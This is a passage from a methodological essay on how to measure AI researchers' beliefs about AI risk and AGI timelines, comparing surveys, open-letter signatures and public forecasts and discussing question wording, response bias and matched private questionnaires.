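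The form of the questions may also have affected the answers. The second survey listed fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have suggested that low figures were normal. The first survey asked for a number without listing options, but some respondents knew that the person asking had a high estimate. It also asked about a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, and this wording confused people. Some commenters thought it included losing a tenth of the future's value, while others thought it meant only losing nearly all of it.

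Even if none of this mattered, a difference between two averages couldn't show why published estimates are lower. Pessimists may publish fewer numbers, or people may lower their numbers before publishing them. Surveying a random sample of researchers who haven't published estimates would make up for the missing pessimists, but not for the lowered numbers.

After two conversations with people who might have found high figures off-putting, one commenter in the discussion noticed that they had unintentionally given a lower chance of powerful AI within ten years than they usually would. This is a small piece of evidence from one person, but if people can shade their estimates without noticing, a promise of confidentiality may not remove the whole effect.

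### What a signature commits someone to

Signed letters are public, dated and easy to count, but a signature doesn't always show what the signer believes. Some people listed as signers may not have signed at all. Of the 105 names on the Leipzig Declaration, a 1995 document against the consensus on climate change, 12 belonged to people who denied having signed it, according to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*. More often the signature is real, but the signer agrees with only part of the letter.

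In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. Thirty-seven contributed, and 21 of them gave interviews.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned of. Of two computer scientists who signed, Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

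The signatories wanted to draw attention to their concerns. Some hoped to give AI companies an excuse to be more cautious, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. They all believed that development was moving too fast and that AI needed some regulation.

The codebook counts a signature on this letter as "stop" for policy. That is fair to someone who wants a pause but doubts it will happen, since wanting a pause doesn't require expecting one. But it is wrong for Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive who signed. He told Struckman and Kupiec that he had not been hoping for a pause and did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. He wanted rules that would let outsiders examine the data and methods used to train AI models.

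The 37 interviewees may not be typical of the early signatories, let alone of the more than 50,000 people who eventually signed. The interviews took place about a month after the letter was published, when it had drawn much criticism, and some signatories may have wanted to distance themselves from it. But all the interviewees read and approved how the paper presented their views, a check that few studies of public statements include.

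*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from employees of AI companies, had 1,386 signatories according to the later count on its website. Its text is more cautious than some descriptions of it.

| Claim | In the letter? |
|---|---|
| AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research | Yes |
| There is a real risk that AI progress outruns people's ability to understand or control the systems | Yes |
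| Society may need the option to buy time | Yes |
| The US government should support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI | Yes |
| Companies should slow down or pause now | No |
| Governments should impose binding limits on AI | No |
| AI could cause human extinction | No |

The letter's signers ask for help to "develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Someone could support building these tools and hope that nobody ever uses them. Strictly, a signature alone should therefore be coded "no position" on policy, with a note that the signer supports preparing for a slowdown. A coder who had only read news reports about an international framework to slow AI would probably enter "restrict" instead.

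The phrase "a real risk" can also mislead coders, because the codebook lists those words as "serious" for the likelihood of catastrophe. But the letter refers to the risk that systems become too hard to understand or control, and the codebook counts only extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future as catastrophe. The signature therefore gets "no position" on this question too.

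About 100 of the signatories added personal comments, which are much more useful to a coder. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it down in order to survive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, considered a US-supported effort essential to the liberties of the free world. All three signed the same sentence, so a study that coded only the signatures would record their positions as identical.

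Pressure to sign, or not to sign, also varies by employer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so their staff had little to fear from signing it, and some may have felt that they ought to. An employee of a company that forbids public statements may fully agree with such a statement and still not sign it. A missing signature is therefore much weaker evidence than a signature, and should not count as opposition.

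### Comparing public and private answers from the same people

The best way to measure the gap between the positions researchers express and the ones they hold is to ask the researchers whose texts the team has already coded. Those who consent fill in a confidential questionnaire, and the team compares each person's answers with the position it coded from their public writings. The collections of AI researchers' statements described earlier did not include this test.

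The questionnaire has three parts, and their order matters:

1. What do you think now? This part uses the codebook's four questions and definitions, with an empty box for any probability.
2. How would you code these passages? The respondent sees their own coded statements and applies the codebook to them.
3. Has your view changed since you wrote them?

If researchers saw their old statements before answering, they might adjust their answers to match. Having them type a probability into an empty box, rather than choose from a list, avoids making some probabilities look more normal than others.

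The test can't be fully anonymous, because someone has to match the answers to the texts. A university survey unit with no stake in the debate could hold the list of names, do the matching, delete the names and return only the matched codes. The team should publish totals only for groups large enough to protect individuals, and email researchers at their personal addresses, since an employer may be able to read work email.

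Respondents must also be told in advance that the team will compare their answers with what they have published, which may push them towards consistency. To test for this, the team can give a randomly chosen subset of respondents a fully anonymous version of the first part. If their average answers differ clearly from those of the matched group, people are not answering the matched version freely.

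In the running example, the team had coded 200 researchers, half of them laboratory staff and half academics. Suppose 150 answer the matched questionnaire (all the numbers are invented):

| | Answered | Concerned only in public | Concerned only in private | Same in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | 75 | 4 | 18 | 53 |
| Academics | 75 | 17 | 4 | 54 |
| Total | 150 | 21 | 22 | 107 |

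Of the 150 researchers, 43 gave a private answer that differed from the position coded from their public writings. More laboratory staff and fewer academics are concerned in private than their writings suggest. The total number of concerned people is almost the same in public and in private, so comparing overall shares would not reveal these differences.

The size of the gap in each group depends only on the people whose two positions differ. With b people concerned only in private, c concerned only in public and n who answered,

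gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For laboratory staff, the gap is (18 − 4)/75, or about 19 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 30. For academics, it is about −17 points, with a 95% interval from −29 to −6. If these gaps also hold for the people who didn't answer, 89% of the laboratory staff who speak publicly are concerned instead of 70%, and 33% of the academics instead of 50%. When the groups are weighted by their true sizes, the overall share falls from 54% to 44%. This doesn't yet account for researchers who say nothing in public.

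The second and third parts of the questionnaire help explain the 43 mismatches. If the author reads a passage differently from the coders and a new reader agrees with the author, the coders made a mistake. If everyone agrees on what the passage means but the author has since changed their mind, the code was right when the text appeared and is now out of date. The remaining mismatches reflect real differences between what people write and what they believe, plus some noise.

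The noise could be large, because many respondents to the 2021 survey warned that their probabilities were uncertain or unstable. The team can measure it by asking 40 people the first part again a month later. If four of them change category, a similar rate among all 150 would produce about 15 mismatches without anyone having misled the public. But wavering should move people in both directions, so it can't easily explain why 18 laboratory staff moved one way and only four the other.

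Getting enough answers will be the hardest part. Cook and colleagues got replies from 14% of the authors they emailed, and Struckman and Kupiec from 26% of the signatories. If only 50 of the 200 answered and their answers followed the same pattern, the interval for laboratory staff would run from about −1 to 39 points, too wide to establish even the direction of the gap. Combining several studies that use the same codebook would help.

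Refusals could bias the result, because the researchers whose private views differ most from their published ones have the most to lose from a leak. The team can check whether those who declined work for particular employers, or whether their public writings were coded differently from those of the researchers who answered. If most of those who declined work at one company, the team should not report a gap between public and private views for that company.

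## Comparing the results with surveys

Surveys of AI researchers differ in their results because they have different respondents and questions. So a difference between a survey result and a figure from public writings doesn't necessarily mean the writings are biased. A team needs to know what a survey's result depends on before using it to check its own figure.

### What the main surveys found

| People surveyed | Date | Number | Result |
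|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six leading AI venues | October 2023 | 2,778 | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome: 5% |
| Authors of AI preprints | June and July 2024 | 4,260 | Existential risk is the greatest worry: 3% |
| Members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | Published 2025 | 475 | Scaling up current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI: 76% |
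| AI experts | Published 2025 | 111 | Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks: 78% |
| Standing panel of AI experts and forecasters | April and May 2026 | At least 264 | Median date for AGI, if it comes before 2100: 2050 |

Each result could support a headline about what AI researchers think, but each comes from a different question. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey in which AAAI members gave their views on one route to AGI. Someone can doubt that this route will work and still fear AGI produced another way. In the same survey, 77% of respondents put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

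Severin Field ran the survey of 111 experts. Most of them agreed that researchers should be concerned, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as survival. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) draws on later interviews with 25 researchers about AI that improves itself. Field reports that researchers at the top AI companies worry more about automating their own job than any other job. Interviews like these are a good source of reasons, but they are a poor way to measure how common a view is, because each person in a group of 25 counts for four percentage points.

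A label such as "optimist" can reveal little about how likely a researcher thinks a catastrophe is. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. One of them might write an essay about the benefits of AI without mentioning that risk. Coders would then correctly enter "no position" on catastrophe, even though the survey would count the same person among those who gave it at least a 5% chance.

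The share of respondents who count as concerned also depends on the threshold. Among all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. A writer who calls the risk "serious" could mean either, so a team can't check the share of writers it classed as concerned against this survey unless it also asks some of those writers for a probability.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. A journal published the 2023 survey in October 2025, and when AI Impacts later responded to critics of that survey, it still described the 2024 results as "coming soon".

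### Do researchers want to slow down?

Sandle reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 survey, 35% wanted slower progress. In the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, according to Tech Brew, four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it. These surveys measured different positions, so the apparent rise in support for slowing down may not reflect a change in opinion.

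The questions were too different for that. Grace and colleagues asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. Their respondents answered:

- much slower: 5%
- somewhat slower: 30%
- current speed: 27%
- somewhat faster: 23%
- much faster: 16%

O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Someone who likes the current speed, or wants it only somewhat faster, can say no to that. Depending on how they read the statement, anywhere from 35% to about 84% of the 2023 respondents might have rejected it. The 40% from 2024 falls within that range, so opinion could have moved in either direction.

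The November figure covers only frontier development, and it combines people who want to stop with those who want to slow down. A team would need separate figures for the two answers, the exact question, the list of people invited and the response rate before treating it as evidence of a change. Asking a new sample from the same venues the 2023 question would be better still.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, is the public text closest to these questions, but someone could sign it and still choose "current speed" in a survey.

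### The 3% who named existential risk

The best-known result from O'Donovan and colleagues also depends on coding, because respondents described their greatest worry in their own words. One researcher sorted a tenth of the 3,718 answers into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and assigned each answer up to three. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam recalls spending a summer as the main coder and accepts that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The team gives no figure for agreement between coders.

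Several categories are close to existential risk:

| Category | Share | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | High-stakes decisions by AI that may not share our interests |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | "I think the most interesting one is AGI" |
| Safety | 1.6% | AGI is approaching and we are not ready |
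| Disempowerment | 1.0% | "Eventual disempowerment of humans" |

The codebook for public writings counts a permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe, so it would include some answers from the other four rows. Because one answer could have several codes, the five categories together cover between 4% and 12% of answers. At 12%, they would be ahead of malicious use, the largest single category at 10.6%. Karanam notes that existential risk did not make the top ten, but a ranking depends on how finely the coders divided everything else. (Merging works for the other side too. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.)

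However one groups the answers, only a small minority named this kind of risk as their greatest worry, though others can still worry about it. Grace and colleagues asked about eleven scenarios separately, including one in which powerful AI pursues the wrong goals and leaves people with less say over what happens. For each scenario, more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, with misinformation highest at 86%.

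### Who answers and who refuses

O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate for their survey, counting everyone who started it. AI Impacts puts the rate for the same survey at 4%, counting only the responses used in the final analysis. The rate was about 5% when based on the number who finished, compared with 14% for AI Impacts' 2023 survey. AI Impacts paid its respondents about $50 each, while O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay theirs.

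AI Impacts also complains that the rival survey's population was not transparent. That seems unfair to the 2026 paper, which names the four subject categories and the dates it used to select the authors it surveyed. A stronger complaint is that the paper did little to measure how people who answered differed from people who didn't.

Critics of the 2023 survey suspect that people who worry about AI were more likely to take it. The best evidence against this is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of extinction of 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about extinction. AI Impacts adds that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest at the questions on extinction.

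Those replies deal with activists and dropouts, but are much less informative about the 85% of invited researchers who never answered anything. Without assumptions about how those researchers would have answered, the share of all invited researchers who would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance could be anywhere from 6% to 91%.

AI Impacts looked up what information it could about the people who didn't take part. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and gave earlier dates and higher probabilities of extinction, so correcting for their lower participation would make the field look more worried. This check is useful, but it can't show whether opinions affected who took part among people of the same sex and from the same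 region.

Thomas Dietterich, for one, refused to take the survey. He told Scientific American that some questions required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. That is a fair objection to those questions, but the survey also had questions about extinction that did not make the assumption, and their medians were 5% or 10%. He also objected that few respondents would have done a careful risk analysis. This applies to every figure in the survey, but it is a stronger reason to doubt the figures as forecasts than as a record of opinion.

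Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the question about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation because she rarely answers such emails from strangers. She suspected that junior people were more likely to reply, and pointed out that the survey did not recruit from the main AI ethics conferences. Seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave for extremely bad outcomes. The data cannot show whether leaving out the ethics conferences mattered, since people who publish only there were never invited.

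AI Impacts is probably right that refusals on principle would have a small effect, provided that the other non-respondents resemble the people who took part. It mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that such refusals might account for 10% of non-respondents, or 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of those people would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance, the share giving it at least 10% would fall from 38% to 35%.

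Some critics point instead to the survey's funders, several of which support work on existential risk. Katja Grace replies that much of the money went to respondents, to reduce bias. The questions and the anonymised answers are public, so people who distrust the funders can at least repeat the analysis.

### Questions that change the answer

The wording of questions would affect a survey's results even if everyone answered. For example, the 2023 respondents' dates for automating every task (2047) and every occupation (2116) were 69 years apart. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't an accident of one sample.

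The questions also differed in what came before them. People asked about tasks first read an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Having just thought about a job that is so hard to automate, they may well have chosen a later date for all occupations.

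Grace and colleagues also used a third, indirect method. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, while the direct questions implied 24 years for tasks and 93 for occupations. A team checking its coded dates against the survey has to choose one of these three figures, and the choice can affect the comparison far more than any likely difference between people who write and people who don't.

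Probabilities of extinction can be even less stable. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public who answered with a percentage gave a median chance of 5%. Others first saw the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents meant a tiny probability when they wrote 5%. Many others wrote 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if those figures were also confused attempts at a very small number. Respondents who had thought more about the subject presumably had more practice with unlikely events, yet they gave similar or somewhat higher figures. These are good arguments, but the next survey could easily test this directly by giving a random half of its sample the "1 in X" version.

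### When a vote share became a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). In 2025 the institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030 and reported that the average expert gave the "rapid" one a 23% chance. In that scenario, AI can outcompete any human software engineer and independently develop new cures for cancer.

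The question had not asked for a chance. It had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that nobody can work out a probability from a predicted vote share alone. Two invented panellists show why:

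- The first is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid".
- The second sees a 70% chance that 5% of the panel will choose it and a 30% chance that 65% will. The average is 0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 65% = 23%.

Both answer 23%, but the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 30% chance.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the institute's report, defended calling the results probabilities, as long as the text made clear that they were about the best match. Asking people to predict the panel's verdict also lets the institute reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. But the institute later changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

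Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario includes a great deal of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Murphy replied that anyone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached that level. Sceptics therefore had an answer they could choose, but a scale starting so high may still have raised everyone's expectations. Testing that would require a second version of the question.

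### Did public statements run a decade early?

AI Impacts compared the MIRI dataset of public predictions with seven survey results from similar groups. Where a survey mixed two groups, the table gives the range between the groups' medians.

| Survey | Similar people in the dataset | Median in statements | Median in survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel interviews | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
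| Kruel interviews | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 conference | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | AGI researchers, others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | In range |
| Klein | Futurists, others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | In range |
| AI@50 conference | AI researchers, others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | In range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts concluded that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than statements do. It called this a ballpark estimate and noted that about half of the surveys gave roughly the dates the statements would suggest.

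The table is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size. Three surveys give a later date, three fall within the range and one gives a slightly earlier date. If the three within the range count as no difference, the average difference is under six years and the median is zero.

The largest difference is also the least reliable. It is based on a median of 2062 for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists, a group with only six predictions since 2000. Elsewhere on the same page, AI Impacts gives that group's median since 2000 as 2101. With 2101 in the last row, the survey's estimate would be 16 years earlier than that of the statements instead of 23 years later, and the average of all seven differences would fall to zero.

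The two Kruel rows have a different problem, because the Kruel interviews are in both the statements and the surveys. Excluding those rows and every comparison that involves the "others" group leaves only the AGI-09 conference row, which has a gap of seven years.

The method may also hide part of a real gap. Surveys usually record people's medians, while many dates in the dataset are only upper limits on them. If the dataset had everyone's true median, its dates would probably be earlier. A gap of some years is therefore plausible, but this table doesn't justify subtracting ten years from a survey or adding ten to a set of essays.

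Later forecasts show a similar mix. Grace and colleagues list several published by 2023. Three had medians earlier than the survey's 2047, with Ajeya Cotra's at 2040, the forecasting group Samotsvety's at 2043 and the prediction site Metaculus's at 2039. Holden Karnofsky's was 2060, 13 years later than the survey's. Some of these forecasts were for AGI and others for AI that transforms the economy, so they aren't a clean test either. All four are more than fifty years earlier than the survey's 2116.

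### A comparison from spring 2026

More recent data makes it possible to compare a survey with statements from almost the same weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The statements are forecasts that FutureSearch collected from thirteen people and updated to April.

The first part of the panel's question about AGI asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The second part asked when that will happen, if it does. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

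FutureSearch's thirteen forecasters gave ordinary medians, without the condition that AGI comes before 2100. The panel's 2050 is therefore the wrong number to put beside theirs. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100 gives

chance by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

chance by 2065 = 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, about halfway between the two dates. This estimate is approximate because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions and assumes the chance rises linearly between the dates, but it is a fairer comparison than 2050.

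FutureSearch's chart ends at 2046, so the medians on it are at least about four years earlier than 2050 and eleven years earlier than 2057. The gap must be larger for most of the thirteen, unless they are all bunched at the end of the chart.

### Splitting the gap

Four things could produce this gap: who gave the forecasts, what they meant by AGI, when they answered, and how they gave their dates.

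The panel and the tracker cover different people. The panel includes economists and policy researchers, and the tracker includes only people who publish precise forecasts of AGI. A survey of 59 leaders and thinkers on AI safety and existential risk, taken before a summit in February 2026, gives some idea of how much this matters. Their median date for AGI was 2033, 17 years before the panel's 2050. Both groups were answering a survey, so the difference can't be explained by who volunteers forecasts, though the two surveys may not have meant quite the same thing by AGI. In the MIRI dataset, AGI researchers' forecasts were 18 years earlier than those of other AI researchers.

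The same applies to risk. The safety leaders gave a median 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, while the conference authors surveyed in 2023 gave a median 5% chance of similar outcomes. According to MIT Sloan, the 272 experts in a 2026 study of AI risks also put catastrophic risks far above the levels usually considered tolerable.

FutureSearch's definition requires that AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The panel's definition is stricter about performance but looser about cost. A commercially available system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, but it may cost up to five times as much as the person. Most of the panel must also agree that this has happened, which could take a while after it does. A footnote to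 the institute's summary instead describes the standard as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks.

These answers don't show how many years of the difference come from the definitions, because no group was asked about both definitions. The gap between tasks and occupations in the 2023 survey shows that a change of definition can shift answers by decades, but it doesn't show how large the effect is here.

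The survey and the tracker are weeks apart, so timing should matter little, though some of the thirteen forecasts are older than April. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier in 14 months. At that exceptional speed, the date would move about three years in three months. Everyone in the tracker who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date, so updating the older forecasts would probably widen the gap.

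The panel's answers also went out of date quickly. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The evaluator METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. A panel that answered a month later might have given earlier dates for AGI.

The condition in the panel's question accounts for about seven years (2050 to 2057), and in this case it makes the gap look smaller than it is. The form of the question can matter too. In the 2023 survey, forecasts from people who named a year for a 50% chance were 17 years earlier than forecasts from people who gave probabilities for fixed years. A forecaster writing in public can choose whichever form feels natural.

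| Part of the gap | Can existing data size it? | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the forecasts | Partly | Perhaps 17 years or more |
| What AGI meant | No | Unknown, possibly large |
| When they answered | Partly | A few years at most |
| How: the condition | Yes | About 7 years |
| How: everything else | No | Unknown |

Adding these sizes together doesn't give the size of the gap, because they come from different groups and they overlap. People who expect AGI soon, for example, may also prefer an easier definition of it.

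A team with its own sample can do better by changing one thing at a time. Suppose that coders find a median date of 2034 in public writings and that a survey of the whole sample gives 2047. The team then goes back to the people who wrote and asks them a series of questions (all the numbers are invented):

| Who answers, and what | Median | Change | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, published forecasts | 2034 | | |
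| Writers, the same forecasts brought up to date | 2033 | −1 | When |
| Writers, with the survey's definition of AGI | 2037 | +4 | What |
| Writers, on the confidential survey form | 2038 | +1 | How |
| Everyone in the sample, on the same form | 2047 | +9 | Who |

The changes add up to 13 years because each row starts where the previous one ended. A different order could divide the total differently, for example if the definition matters more to people who don't write about AI. To stop people from repeating their earlier answers, the team can give each version to a different random group of writers, though a few dozen writers would be too few for that.

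The thirteen people in FutureSearch's tracker are few enough to ask directly. If they answered both parts of the panel's question, any remaining difference from the panel would come mainly from who they are. If most of them changed their dates to near 2050, the definition and the form of the question would explain most of the gap.
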